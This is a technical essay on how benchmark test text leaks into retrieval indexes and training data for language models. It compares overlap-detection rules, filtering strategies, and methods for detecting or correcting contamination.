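Training 50 times on one text normally makes a model worse at predicting anything else, as the figures for ArXiv and PubMed show. It should help only if the test document is very similar to that text. Of the 13 sources in the full results, repetition did the least harm on the four at the top of the table, and SIFT had its largest advantage on the same four. Close copies of many of their test documents in the index would explain this pattern. GPT-Neo had also gained about 15% or more on three of these four sources in the 2024 experiments.

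Hübotter and colleagues also found that SIFT beat ordinary nearest neighbours by a large margin on test documents for which it chose the same text every time. They concluded that repeated steps on the closest neighbour are sometimes beneficial, but did not examine whether those neighbours were copies. The evidence from the table is also uneven because some sources had small samples. The standard error for repeated training was 16.7 percentage points on grant abstracts and 20.6 on Enron emails.

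Like Hardt and Sun, they left the validation and test sets out of the index, but this doesn't remove copies of test text from the training set. In their most prominent result, SIFT lowered the 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 from 0.640 to 0.557 bits per byte, the best result on the Pile up to then. The models it overtook had no access to the index during the test, so the ranking partly reflects what the index contained.

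They also disagreed with Hardt and Sun about the order of the steps, finding that training from nearest to farthest gave the same final result as the reverse.

### Gains that may not need copies

Bertolissi, Hübotter and colleagues (2025), in *Local Mixtures of Experts*, made the split a standard part of the test. They searched with the first 50 tokens of each Wikipedia article, or the first 200 tokens of each Python file, and scored only what followed. They wrote that using the scored text as the query "would invalidate the evaluation". They described no step for removing near-duplicates, so a copy of a whole file could still improve the score.

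Bertolissi and colleagues found much smaller gains than Hardt and Sun did in 2024. With 100 neighbours, test-time training lowered the perplexity of the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 from 8.674 to 7.559 on Wikipedia and from 2.611 to 2.441 on Python code. The average loss in bits per token, which is the base-2 logarithm of perplexity, fell to about 94% of its original value on Wikipedia and 93% on Python code. Both the model and the documents differ from Hardt and Sun's, so the split alone does not explain the smaller gains.

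Ordinary fine-tuning on the whole collection achieved about 73% of test-time training's reduction in bits on Wikipedia, but only 17% on Python code. Most of the gain on code therefore depended on text close to each test file, which could be copies, similar programs or both.

Their own method sorts the training documents into 100 clusters in advance and trains a small set of additional weights, called an adapter, on each one. At test time it merges the adapters whose clusters are closest to the query. A cluster of Python files holds about 72,000 documents on average, so a single copy has much less influence than in TTT-NN. With up to ten adapters, the method outperformed test-time training on Wikipedia for both models they tested. On Python code, it achieved about 69% of test-time training's reduction for Llama 3.2 but only 30% for Qwen2.5. Close copies therefore seem unnecessary for the gain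 on Wikipedia, but they may contribute more to the gain on code.

Hübotter, Wolf and colleagues (2025), in *Specialization after Generalization*, offer an explanation for such gains that doesn't involve copying. They argue that a model has too few parameters to be accurate on every subject at once. Training on neighbours lets it temporarily trade accuracy elsewhere for accuracy on the subject at hand, even when it has seen all the neighbours before. They first tested this on photographs from ImageNet, a standard image collection. Retraining only the last layer of a classifier on the 50 nearest training images raised accuracy from 71.3% to 72.6%.

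Their theory predicts that larger models should benefit less, and they also found this in language modelling on the Pile. However, copying could produce the same trend, because a better model usually has less to learn from a copy. In the two-outcome example, a model that starts at a probability of 0.60 saves 0.20 bits with one step on the copy, compared with 0.84 bits for a model that starts at 0.20. To distinguish the two explanations, a test has to remove the copies and check how much of the gain remains.

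Some newer test-time training avoids this problem because it doesn't need a corpus index that could contain the test items. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2025) train on a loss derived from the test input itself, including for the visual puzzles of the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus.

*ThinkRetrieve* (2026) describes a system that retrieves written-out reasoning for maths questions. Its developers removed texts that were too similar to the test questions, then searched the remaining corpus for the nearest neighbour of each of 500 questions from Math-500 and 500 from GSM8K. The highest cosine similarity was 0.898, just below the removal threshold of 0.90, and they conclude that no near-duplicates remain. But the audit uses the same kind of measure as the filter, so it mainly confirms that the filter worked. The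 average similarity for Math-500 was still about 0.86, and a reworded question just below the threshold would have passed both checks.

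## Choosing a rule for detecting overlap

To find test text in an index, an evaluator needs a rule for deciding when a test item and a stored text overlap too much. Projects have chosen very different rules, and some miss a question that a web page quotes word for word.

Most rules compare n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words or tokens. A text of L words has L − n + 1 of them. Suppose a page quotes a 50-word test question in full, and the index stores that part of the page as a 256-word passage. With n = 13, the question has 38 n-grams and the passage has 244. All 38 also occur in the passage.

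### Jaccard similarity and containment

Jaccard similarity is the number of n-grams that two texts share, divided by the number of distinct n-grams in both together. If Q is the set of n-grams in the question and P is the set in the passage:

J = |Q ∩ P| / |Q ∪ P|

For the quoted question, J = 38 / 244, or 15.6%. In their question-answering tests, Shao and colleagues removed a retrieved passage only if its 13-gram Jaccard similarity to the question was at least 80%. They report that RETRO used the same threshold. CompactDS, the datastore from *Frustratingly Simple Retrieval Improves Challenging, Reasoning-Intensive Benchmarks*, has a 70% threshold. The passage stays in the retrieval results under both thresholds, so the model can read the whole question and any answer printed below it.

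Jaccard similarity is a standard tool for finding duplicate documents, and Shao and colleagues also used it for that. It works well for this because two copies of a document are about equally long. It also takes little computation to estimate with MinHash, which assigns a random number to every n-gram and records the lowest number in each text. The chance that two texts have the same lowest number equals their Jaccard similarity, so MinHash estimates the similarity by repeating this with many random numberings and counting how often the lowest numbers match. With 128 numberings, the standard error at a true similarity of 80% is about 3.5 percentage points, so the estimate for a pair near the threshold can fall on either side of it.

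In a contamination check, the two texts often have very different lengths. What matters is whether the passage contains the question, however much other text surrounds it. Containment measures this by dividing by the question's n-grams alone:

C = |Q ∩ P| / |Q|

For the quoted question, C = 38 / 38, or 100%.

### How the text unit changes the result

When a passage of p words quotes a whole question of q words, the 13-gram Jaccard similarity between them is (q − 12) / (p − 12). In a 256-word passage, the question would need at least 208 words to reach 80%, or 183 words to exceed 70%. Few benchmark questions are that long, apart from reading-comprehension items that include a passage to read.

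The formula also causes the rule to miss passages that contain too much text besides the question. For a 50-word question, a passage can contain at most 9 other words and still be caught under the 80% rule, or 16 under the 70% rule. Both rules would therefore remove a record that contains only the question and "Answer: B", but not a revision page with ten questions on it.

Shao and colleagues split their documents into passages of at most 256 words and compared each question with the retrieved passages, so their rule can fail in this way. Whether the CompactDS rule can fail the same way depends on what text the developers compared with each question. They describe removing "paragraphs", but they also split their documents into 256-word passages. If they filtered ordinary paragraphs before splitting, the rule would catch a question in its own paragraph. If the "paragraphs" are the 256-word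 passages, the rule would miss most questions.

Language-modelling tests have the opposite problem, because the test text can be longer than the passage. Shao and colleagues scored stretches of 512 tokens, roughly 380 English words. If a 256-word passage is an exact copy of part of such a stretch, the two share 244 of the stretch's 368 13-grams, for a Jaccard similarity of 66%. The 80% rule would therefore not exclude the passage, even though every word in it is test text.

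This probably explains why Shao and colleagues added a second rule for language modelling, which removes any passage that shares a run of at least 32 tokens with the scored text. They call this addition critical for removing near-identical documents. Anyone repeating their procedure should check the code, because one description in their appendix gives a run of 13 instead of 32.

### Shared runs

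A run-based rule flags a pair of texts if their longest shared run of words or tokens is at least k long. Checking for a shared k-gram is the same test, since any shared run of length k or more contains a shared k-gram. Projects that use these two descriptions therefore differ only in the length they require and the text they search.

The quoted question shares a run of 50 words with its passage, so every run-based rule in use would flag it. The length of the passage doesn't affect this, but where the index splits the page can. If the split falls in the middle of the question, each of the two passages contains a run of only 25 words, which a 32-word rule would miss.

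Fang and colleagues avoided this problem by checking whole documents. They dropped a document if it shared a run of 16 tokens with any MMLU question, or a run of 26 tokens with any Math-500 problem. They chose these lengths by reading the matches, and found that shorter runs removed too much. Their tokenizer splits numbers into single digits, so a run can consist of a few long numbers and hardly any words. This may be why they required a longer run for mathematics.

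Shao and colleagues also tried a strict rule with a run of eight words. They note that documents often share eight words without being close copies. For example, two unrelated exam papers could both contain the phrase "which of the following statements best describes the main idea of the passage". But a rule can't match an item shorter than the run it requires, so an MMLU question of 15 tokens could appear in full in a document without triggering Fang and colleagues' rule.

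### Coverage and weighted scores

Coverage is the share of an item's tokens that belong to at least one n-gram found in the other text:

coverage = (tokens of the item inside a shared n-gram) / (all tokens of the item)

Weerawardhena, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report*, used this measure to check public training datasets for test questions. They flagged an item if shared 8-grams covered more than 50% of its tokens. The quoted question has 100% coverage.

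Small edits lower coverage much less than they lower containment. Suppose someone copies the 50-word question but changes the 13th, 26th and 39th words. The unchanged runs are 12, 12, 12 and 11 words long, so no 13-gram matches and the 13-gram containment falls from 100% to zero. Coverage by 8-grams is still 47 / 50, or 94%.

A sound rule can still fail in practice, as Weerawardhena and colleagues' check of Open-Platypus shows. The dataset is known to contain problems from MATH. A search for exact copies found 97.8% of the benchmark, but their 8-gram rule found only 42.8%. An exact copy of at least eight tokens has full coverage, so the rule should have found nearly all of the problems that the exact search did. The shortfall must come mostly from how they ran the rule, perhaps from the step that retrieved chunks for comparison. A simple way to catch such faults is to first run the filter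 on a dataset with known contamination.

*K2-Horizon* describes a more elaborate version that its developers used on their training data in 2026. It is based on decon, a tool from the Allen Institute for AI that Gowtham and colleagues also used for the FLUX corpus. The developers split each benchmark item into a question, an answer and, if there is one, a passage. They then look up every 8-token run of a training document in an index of benchmark n-grams and extend each match token by token.

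The resulting score gives more weight to rare n-grams and requires a closer match for short items. A document that copies only the question scores lower than one that also copies the answer. The developers remove the whole document if the score is 0.85 or higher. About 87% of the matches they removed scored at least 0.95, so most were nearly exact copies. They chose 8-token runs instead of the tool's default of 5 to require a longer overlap.

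These are the lexical rules, meaning those that compare wording:

| Project | Rule for removing or flagging text | Text compared with the test item |
|---|---|---|
| Shao and colleagues, questions | 13-gram Jaccard of at least 80% | Passages of up to 256 words |
| Shao and colleagues, language modelling | The same, or a shared run of 32 tokens | Passages of up to 256 words |
| CompactDS | 13-gram Jaccard above 70% | Paragraphs |
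| Fang and colleagues, MMLU | A shared run of 16 tokens | Whole documents |
| Fang and colleagues, Math-500 | A shared run of 26 tokens | Whole documents |
| Weerawardhena and colleagues | 8-gram coverage above 50% | Retrieved chunks |
| *K2-Horizon* | Weighted score of at least 0.85 | Whole documents |

### Short questions, rewordings and quotations

Evaluators can test a rule on a few difficult cases before they apply it to a whole index. The table shows the lexical measures for six such cases. For simplicity, each word counts as one token and the stored text is a 256-word passage.

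| What the passage contains | 13-gram Jaccard | 13-gram containment | Longest shared run | 8-gram coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 50-word question, word for word | 15.6% | 100% | 50 words | 100% |
| The same question with three words changed | 0% | 0% | 12 words | 94% |
| A 10-word question, word for word | 0% | Undefined | 10 words | 100% |
| A paraphrase of the question | 0% | 0% | A few words | 0% |
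| A translation of the question | 0% | 0% | Almost none | 0% |
| A famous quotation that the question also uses | 6.8% | 47% | 30 words | 60% |

A 10-word question such as "What happens to yeast when dough goes into a refrigerator?" has no 13-grams, so its Jaccard similarity to any passage is zero and its containment is zero divided by zero. A program might treat the undefined value as zero and report the question as clean. Many search-engine queries are this short, so a low count of 13-gram matches for Natural Questions is weak evidence that its questions are absent from an index. Adding the answer options makes a multiple-choice item longer, but websites may print the options in a different order.

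Shao and colleagues dealt with the reverse case, in which the stored text is too short. They removed all passages of fewer than 13 words because many were duplicates or meaningless phrases that the 13-gram rule could not detect. Before this, the search tended to return short passages that repeated words from the question but did not help answer it.

The lexical rules in the table all miss translations, and they miss paraphrases unless some long phrases survive. The earlier forum post, "Will the fridge kill my yeast?", and its reply share no 8-gram with the baker's question. A French worksheet with a translation of the question might share only "5 °C". *K2-Horizon* states that its method does not find paraphrases or translations. Spiesberger and colleagues likewise found that standard filters missed nearly all semantic duplicates.

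In the last case, a 50-word question quotes the 30-word first sentence of the Gettysburg Address and then asks about its grammar. The index contains a biography of Lincoln that quotes the same sentence. Rules that require a matching run of 8, 16 or 26 words flag the biography, and so does the 50% coverage rule. For a question benchmark this is a false alarm, since the biography contains neither the question about grammar nor its answer. For a language-modelling test the overlap is contamination, because the biography supplies 30 words that the model has to predict. The effect on the score may still be small if the model already knows the speech.

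Giving rare n-grams more weight can prevent this kind of false alarm, but only if rarity is measured in the right corpus. The sentence is common on the web, so weights from a web corpus would make it count for little. It may occur only once in a collection of benchmark questions, and weights from that collection would make it count as strong evidence of copying.

None of these lexical rules gets every case right. A run of 8 catches the edited and short questions but also flags the quotation, while a run of 32 doesn't flag the quotation but misses those questions. An evaluator can combine several rules but will still miss paraphrases and translations.

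### Embedding search

Embeddings reflect meaning as well as wording, so they can find reworded questions. The usual measure is cosine similarity. For the embeddings a and b of two texts, it is:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The dot has the same meaning as it did for gradients, and ‖a‖ is the length of a, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The value is 1 when the two embeddings point in the same direction. A multilingual embedding model can also give a question and its translation similar embeddings.

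Embeddings also place different questions close together when they share a subject. Weerawardhena and colleagues searched Tülu 3, a public collection of training examples, for text similar to benchmark items. With embeddings alone, they found matches for 83.0% of GSM8K. After a language model judged the matches, the figure fell to 4.4%. For HumanEval, a set of Python exercises, it fell from 100% to 46.3%. The model judged only a subset of the matches, so the lower figures may be too low, but the drop is large enough to show that embedding similarity alone is a poor measure of contamination.

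*What Should We Remove?* (Xin, 2026) tested eight rules against human labels. Xin compared 16 mathematics training datasets with six benchmarks, including GSM8K and Math-500. Two reviewers labelled 594 pairs of training and benchmark problems without seeing the scores. They agreed on 89.4% of the pairs, and a third review settled the rest.

Two figures describe how well each rule did. Precision is the share of flagged pairs that are really contaminated, and recall is the share of contaminated pairs that the rule flags:

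precision = true positives / (true positives + false positives)

recall = true positives / (true positives + false negatives)

These are Xin's results for six of the rules on datasets and benchmark questions that were not used to choose a threshold. Each of the three cosine rules also flags everything the lexical rule flags. The last column gives the number of training problems each rule would remove from all 16 datasets, which hold about 1.67 million in total.

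| Rule | Precision | Recall | Problems removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact or nearly exact match | 100% | 7% | 82 |
| Lexical match | 70% | 30% | 1,021 |
| Cosine of at least 0.80 | 16% | 99% | 16,067 |
| Cosine of at least 0.90 | 67% | 88% | 2,720 |
| Cosine of at least 0.95 | 82% | 63% | 1,491 |
| Language-model judge, with fixed rules for unjudged pairs | 98% | 98% | 1,314 |

None of the cosine thresholds combined high precision with high recall. Maths datasets reuse problems with different numbers, and these variants can have as high a cosine similarity to a benchmark problem as a paraphrase does. A judge can compare the numbers and the question, which isn't possible from a single similarity score.

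The results also varied a lot between datasets. On the pairs set aside for choosing a threshold, the 0.90 rule had a precision of 22%, compared with 67% in the table, and the lexical rule had a precision of 18%, compared with 70%. An evaluator therefore can't copy a threshold from another project and assume it will work as well. Cosine values also depend on the embedding model, so Xin's figures do not show how many duplicates the 0.90 threshold in *ThinkRetrieve* let through.

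The recall figures for every rule are limited too, because they leave out any contaminated pairs that the initial search missed. Xin's datasets are also all in English and about mathematics.

Xin labels a problem with changed numbers as a different problem. Under Spiesberger and colleagues' broader definition of a semantic duplicate, some such problems would count as contamination. The choice matters for retrieval because a worked solution to the same problem with other numbers may contain every step the model needs. Evaluators should choose a definition before they label anything, since the choice can turn many false positives into true positives.

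### Adding a language-model judge

NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a recent procedure with a judge. The developers used it to check the data for the last stages of training against 30 benchmarks:

1. They reduce each training example to its problem statement and remove template text that recurs throughout its dataset.
2. They compare it with every benchmark question in two ways, by counting how many of the question's n-grams occur in the example and by measuring the similarity of their embeddings. The most similar pairs go on a shortlist.
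3. A language model judges each pair on the shortlist. It can label the pair as a direct copy, a paraphrase, a leak of the answer or a leak of the method, or as harmless, for example because only the style is similar. It also rates how severe the contamination is.
4. They remove the training example if the judge finds severe contamination with any benchmark question.

The procedure removed 20,671 examples, about 0.09% of the data. These examples matched 1,808 benchmark questions (6.0% of the total) from 22 of the 30 benchmarks. The judge rated only about 3% of the pairs it examined as severely contaminated, so an embedding or n-gram threshold loose enough to produce the same shortlist would have removed mostly harmless text.

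To test the procedure, the developers made more than 10,000 altered versions of questions from two benchmarks, with changes ranging from typing errors and cropping to paraphrases, translations and more abstract versions. They mixed these with a similar number of harmless texts from the same fields. The judge identified 87.5% of the altered questions from Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line tasks, and 79.1% of those from GPQA Diamond, a subset of GPQA. It wrongly flagged only one harmless text.

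The test gives a useful estimate of how many reworded questions go undetected, roughly one in eight and one in five. The low number of false alarms is less informative, because the harmless pairs on a real shortlist were selected for their close resemblance to a benchmark question and may be harder to judge than other texts from the same field. If the judge wrongly flagged 1% of them, about 10 of every 1,000 pairs would be false alarms, which is a third of the roughly 30 it flagged.

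A judge is practical in a retrieval evaluation because the search has already narrowed the index to a few passages per question. An evaluator who retrieves three passages for each MMLU test question has about 42,000 pairs to judge, regardless of the index's size. The judge should see the test answer as well as the question, because it may otherwise overlook a passage that states the answer without repeating the question.

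### Setting a threshold by hand-labelling

An evaluator who can't use a judge for every pair still has to choose a threshold, and can choose one by labelling a sample. Suppose a search returns 10,000 pairs of test questions and passages. The evaluator calculates the containment of each pair, sorts the pairs into four bands and draws a random sample from each. Someone who can't see the scores then labels the sampled pairs.

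| Containment | Pairs | Labelled | Contaminated among the labelled | Estimated contaminated pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% or more | 400 | 50 | 48 | 384 |
| 50% to 80% | 600 | 50 | 30 | 360 |
| 20% to 50% | 2,000 | 50 | 5 | 200 |
| Below 20% | 7,000 | 100 | 1 | 70 |

The last column gives the estimated number of contaminated pairs in each band, scaled up from the sample. In the second band, for example, 30 of the 50 sampled pairs were contaminated, so the estimate is 60% of the band's 600 pairs, or 360. The four bands together hold an estimated 1,014 contaminated pairs.

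With a threshold of 50%, the rule flags the 1,000 pairs in the top two bands, of which 744 are contaminated. Its precision is 744 / 1,000, or 74%, and its recall is 744 / 1,014, or 73%. Raising the threshold to 80% increases precision to 96% but lowers recall to 38%. Lowering it to 20% raises recall to 93%, but precision falls to 31%.

The scaling is essential because the samples contain a far larger share of the high-scoring pairs than of the low-scoring ones. Of the 84 contaminated pairs in the samples, 78 are in the top two bands, so counting the labels without scaling would give a recall of 93% instead of 73%.

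The lowest band is also the main source of uncertainty, because the one contaminated pair sampled from it represents 70 in the estimate. If the sample had contained three such pairs, the estimate for the band would be 210 and recall at the 50% threshold would be 64%. More pairs in the low bands are therefore worth labelling, even though nearly all of them will be harmless.

Xin took two further precautions that also apply here. First, before labelling began, Xin set the target as the lowest cosine threshold with a precision of at least 90%, counting uncertain pairs as errors. No threshold met the target, and Xin reported this instead of relaxing the target. Second, Xin chose the threshold on 448 pairs and checked the rules on the other 146, which came from separate datasets and benchmark questions. Without such a check, a threshold may look better than it is because it fits the labelled sample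 by chance.

Xin also checked whether removing a training problem was a mistake. A problem can be harmless in relation to one benchmark question and a copy of another, so reviewers looked at every candidate match for 80 problems. The 0.80 cosine rule would have removed 59 of them, and 52 of these removals were clearly wrong. The rule with the judge would have removed six, with no confirmed mistakes and one unclear case. Even if all six removals were correct, the sample is so small that the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 39%, the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval.

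The precision an evaluator needs depends on the claim. Missed copies make retrieval look better than it is, while false alarms usually make it look worse because they remove passages close to the question, including text that retrieval is supposed to find. An evaluator who only wants to show that a gain survives decontamination can therefore accept many false alarms. Estimating the size of the gain requires both high precision and high recall.

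Labelling retrieved pairs misses copies that the search never returned, which also matter if the evaluator plans to clean the whole index. To test whether the filter catches such copies, the evaluator can add some test questions to a trial version of the index, in their original wording and as paraphrases, translations and quotations inside longer pages, and then count how many of each the filter removes. The added copies should be split into passages by the same rules as the rest of the index, so that the trial also exposes failures like that of the Jaccard rule on the 256-word passage.

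## Removing overlapping text from the index

An evaluator who has chosen a matching rule can apply it to the whole corpus before building the index, or only to the passages the search returns for each test item.

### Filtering the corpus or the search results

Filtering a corpus protects everything later built from it. Gowtham and colleagues filtered the raw documents before any other processing, so their filter covers both models trained on the corpus and indexes made from it. *Frustratingly Simple Retrieval Improves Challenging, Reasoning-Intensive Benchmarks* also filtered its datastore, CompactDS, before releasing the finished index. Its filter covers only the benchmarks planned for the paper, so anyone who wants to run a different benchmark on the index, or apply a stricter rule, has to filter again.

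Filtering a whole corpus also takes a lot of memory and processor time. Shao and colleagues estimated that removing duplicates from MassiveDS, their datastore of 1.4 trillion tokens, would take 1.5 TB of memory and 933 hours of processor time with the less demanding of two standard methods. A 64-core server with enough memory could finish a single pass in about 15 hours. But Shao and colleagues wanted to compare many filters, datastore sizes and random samples, and each variant would have needed its own pass and its own index.

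They therefore do the expensive steps once and filter late:

1. They split the corpus into passages of at most 256 words, divide the passages into shards (32 for each web crawl and 8 for every other source), and embed them.
2. For each test query, they find the K = 1,000 nearest passages in every shard, merge the lists and keep the 1,000 nearest overall.
3. They remove passages that nearly duplicate one another and passages that overlap too much with the test item.
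4. To imitate a smaller datastore, they keep each remaining passage with a fixed probability p.
5. They put the k = 3 nearest of the remaining passages in the prompt.

Shao and colleagues argue that decontaminating at step 3 gives the same result as cleaning the whole datastore first. An exact search scores each passage separately, so deleting one passage doesn't change the order of the others. The three best passages in a clean index are therefore the first three clean passages in the original ranking. Filtering the top K finds them if at least three of the K passages are clean.

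For example, take K = 100, the number of documents that Fang and colleagues keep before reranking, and k = 3. If the passages ranked 1, 2 and 5 contain the baker's question, the filter removes them and the prompt gets passages 3, 4 and 6. If the evaluator had cut the list to three passages before filtering, only passage 3 would be left.

If 98 websites have copied the question, the copies fill the first 98 places and only two clean passages remain, even though the index may hold thousands of useful ones further down. A search with K = 1,000 would have found enough. In general, fewer than k passages remain when the filter removes more than K − k.

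Shao and colleagues also write that their pipeline matches the more compute-intensive one "with high probability", but this refers to the random sampling in step 4. With p = 0.01, sampling keeps 10 of 1,000 passages on average, and the chance that at least three remain is 99.7%. If step 3 had already removed 300 passages, the chance would be 97.1%. This calculation can't show that K is large enough for decontamination, because copies gather at the top of the ranking instead of being spread through it at random. It is safer to count the clean passages for each query and repeat the search with a larger K if there are fewer than k. Shao and colleagues describe this fallback for their sampling step but didn't use it, because they rarely ran out of passages.

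Early and late filtering also need exact search to return the same passages. An approximate index built from a cleaned corpus may have different clusters from one built from the original corpus, and so return different passages. The CompactDS developers compared approximate with exact search on GPQA questions and found that the approximate index returned only 82% of the ten nearest passages in one source and 80% in another.

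Shao and colleagues also compare a passage only with the question that retrieved it, while a corpus filter normally compares it with every question in the benchmark. A worksheet that contains question 12 and its answer can therefore remain in the results for question 13. This is usually harmless, but some benchmarks contain several versions of the same question, and the answer to one version can reveal the answer to another.

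When a filter removes passages, the nearest ones it didn't catch take their place. If a reworded copy of the baker's question ranked fourth behind three exact copies, removing those copies moves it to first. Evaluators should therefore inspect the passages that reach the model as well as the ones the filter removed.

### Removing a passage or a whole document

Deleting only the matching text can leave the answer behind. For web search results, the CompactDS developers removed every paragraph that shared 13 consecutive words with the question. On the teacher's revision page, this rule would delete the baker's question, but "Answer: B" would remain if it were in its own paragraph. The model's prompt would then contain the bare answer shortly before the question.

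Splitting pages into fixed-length passages causes the same problem. Suppose a page contains a 50-word question followed by a 100-word worked solution, and the index splits the page every 256 words. In 100 of the 256 possible positions, or 39%, the split falls after the question but before the end of the solution. At least part of the solution is then in a passage that contains none of the question, so searching for the question's wording cannot find it.

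Removing whole documents avoids this. Fang and colleagues drop a document after a single match, while *Olmo 3* extends each match in both directions, counts the neighbouring n-grams that also match, and removes the document only if the count is high enough. Both methods can remove an entire textbook because of one exercise.

Removing a whole document discards more useful text when the document is long. The web pages in CompactDS average about 420 words, so losing one matters little. The books average roughly 40,000 words, and a single book may explain the subjects of many other test questions.

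*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a compromise first used for GPT-3's training data. The method cuts a document at each match and discards the whole document only after more than 10 cuts. It ignores n-grams that occur more than 10,000 times in the corpus, so common phrases don't trigger cuts. This keeps most of a textbook, but it can also keep a solution that appears further down the page.

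Evaluators could remove short documents that contain matching text from the index entirely. In long documents, they could delete only the matching passage and the passages immediately before and after it. An answer key at the back of a book would remain in the index, but it would be of little use without the numbered questions.

### Excluding text by origin and date

Translations and thorough rewordings pass any filter that compares wording. Evaluators can exclude some of them based on their source or when they were written.

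When Borgeaud and colleagues trained RETRO, their index contained the training documents, so a chunk's nearest neighbour could come from the same document and include the text that the model had to predict. They therefore dropped all neighbours from that document. An evaluation needs the same rule if the index contains other parts of the test documents, such as earlier chapters of a book. But the rule relies on document identifiers, so it misses a copy of the same page on another website, which has a different identifier.

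Withholding a source has the same weakness. Borgeaud and colleagues removed the articles in WikiText-103's validation and test sets from their Wikipedia data and filtered the whole corpus by Jaccard similarity. RETRO's test perplexity was 18.97 with Wikipedia as the index and 3.92 with the full collection of about 1.8 trillion tokens. The drop was partly because the filter had missed some overlapping text, and text from the withheld articles was evidently still present elsewhere in the collection.

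Filtering by date can be more reliable than matching text, because an index can't contain text written after its builder collected the data, even as a paraphrase or translation. Borgeaud and colleagues made a test set from Wikipedia articles that editors had added or heavily revised in September 2021, months after the data collection. New articles can still reuse old text, so the researchers also manually removed any that strongly overlapped with the training data.

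For a question benchmark, the evaluator can leave out web crawls made after the benchmark's release. MassiveDS includes crawls from July 2019, May 2020, April 2021, May 2022 and June 2023. MMLU appeared in September 2020, so the first two can't contain pages that quote it. These two crawls may still contain the exam papers or textbooks that MMLU's questions came from. The crawl date is safer to filter by than the date printed on a page, since the owner may have edited the page after the printed date.

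If the dates are unknown, an evaluator can remove a whole source as a check. The CompactDS developers removed one source at a time, although their aim was to learn which sources were useful. Without the mathematics collection, Llama 3.1 8B's score on MATH fell from 50.3% to 47.7%, close to its 46.9% without retrieval. Most of the gain therefore depended on that collection, but the experiment can't show whether the collection supplied copied problems or useful mathematics.

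### Filtering text for test-time training

In test-time training, the filter has to cover all the text the model trains on. In TTT-NN, this includes the later chunks of long neighbours, which the search does not use. Suppose the fourth chunk of a five-chunk email thread quotes the test email. A filter that checks only the opening lets the thread through, and the model trains on the test text. A filter that checks only the retrieved chunks would leave a similar gap in RETRO, because the model also receives each chunk's continuation.

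The filter should also compare each neighbour with the whole test document, because in a split evaluation, a neighbour that copies only the second half contains all of the scored text without overlapping the query.

When the filter removes a neighbour, the next clean one should take its place. If an evaluator drops 10 of 50 neighbours without replacing them, the model takes fewer training steps, and this alone could reduce the gain.

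Some methods need the filter even earlier. SIFT can use all 50 of its steps on one copy of the test text, so the evaluator should clean its 200 candidates before SIFT selects any. Bertolissi and colleagues train their adapters on the corpus before the test begins, so filtering the search results would be too late and the evaluator has to filter the corpus itself.

### Test text that the models have already seen

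Cleaning the index does not undo contamination from test text the model saw during pretraining. Fang and colleagues filtered the text they retrieved but do not describe filtering their pretraining data, so their scores with and without retrieval may both be too high.

The embedding model may also have been trained on test text. Hardt and Sun trained theirs on the Pile's training set, which contains near-exact copies of some held-out documents. An embedding model can't output an answer, but it might learn to place a test question close to the passage that answers it. This effect is probably small. When Shao and colleagues tried three embedding models on a tenth of MassiveDS, MMLU scores differed by less than one percentage point, although they didn't choose the models to test for contamination.

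#### Detecting weight contamination with CoDeC

*Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues, 2026) describes CoDeC, a test for weight contamination. The test works because an example from an unfamiliar dataset usually helps a model predict other items from that dataset. If the model has memorised the dataset, the example adds little and may disrupt its recall.

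For each item x, CoDeC computes the average log-probability that the model gives to the item's tokens. It then puts another random item from the dataset in front of x and computes the average again. The score is the share of items for which the added example made the model less confident:

Δ(x) = (average log-probability with the example) − (average log-probability without it)

score = (number of items with Δ(x) < 0) / (number of items)

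Zawalski and colleagues tested CoDeC on 13 models with known training data. Datasets the models had trained on scored higher than unseen datasets in 99.9% of comparisons, compared with 89.6% for the best of three older methods. About 100 items were enough for a stable score.

They treat a score above 80% as a warning and recommend comparing several models on the same dataset, because most unseen datasets score below 20% but very varied ones can reach 60%. A high score doesn't prove that the model trained on the benchmark itself, because training on closely related text has the same effect. The method also needs token probabilities, and it gives one score for a whole dataset, so it can't identify the leaked questions.

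CoDeC may therefore miss a partial leak. Suppose a model has memorised 14% of a benchmark, and the added example lowers its confidence on all of those questions and on 20% of the others. The score is 0.14 + 0.86 × 0.20, or about 31%. This is far below the warning level, so the leak would be visible only if other models scored about 20% on the same benchmark.

#### Correcting the score at test time

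*When Benchmarks Leak* describes DeconIEP, a method that tries to remove the effect of leaked questions during the test. A language model converts each token of the prompt into a list of numbers. DeconIEP uses a small additional network to change each of these numbers by at most 0.001. The developers train this network on 400 benchmark questions to make the suspect model's outputs resemble those of a reference model that has seen less of the benchmark. The reference is usually the same model before fine-tuning.

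To test the method, they fine-tuned models on general instructions mixed with benchmark questions, each repeated three times. They also trained clean versions without the benchmark questions. These are the accuracies on the leaked questions:

| Model and benchmark | Clean model | Contaminated model | After DeconIEP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, TruthfulQA | 47.4% | 98.6% | 53.6% |
| Llama 3, MMLU | 57.6% | 92.1% | 74.1% |
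| Mistral, TruthfulQA | 28.7% | 97.6% | 53.3% |
| Mistral, MMLU | 45.1% | 89.2% | 45.8% |
| Qwen2.5, TruthfulQA | 55.5% | 97.6% | 62.0% |
| Qwen2.5, MMLU | 67.0% | 90.5% | 78.5% |

The corrected scores are still between 0.7 and 24.6 percentage points too high. In a real evaluation, the evaluator has no clean model to compare with, so they can't tell how much of the inflation remains. DeconIEP also changed accuracy on a benchmark that hadn't leaked by 0.9 to 4.1 points. Allowing changes of up to 0.003 reduced Llama 3's remaining inflation on MMLU from 16.5 to 3.4 points, but the change in accuracy on the other benchmark rose from 4.1 to 7.0 points.

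DeconIEP requires access to the model's internals and a suitable reference. The reference doesn't have to be clean, as results were largely stable with up to 30% contamination. But the method is designed for leaks during fine-tuning. If the test text was in the pretraining corpus, as it often is when the index comes from the same corpus, the version before fine-tuning was trained on it too.

*Uncertainty-based Debiasing and Unlearning for Decontamination* (2026) proposes another correction and also studies test data leaked during fine-tuning. Training on half of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, raised scores on that half by 17.2 points for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and 24.6 points for a Qwen model of the same size.

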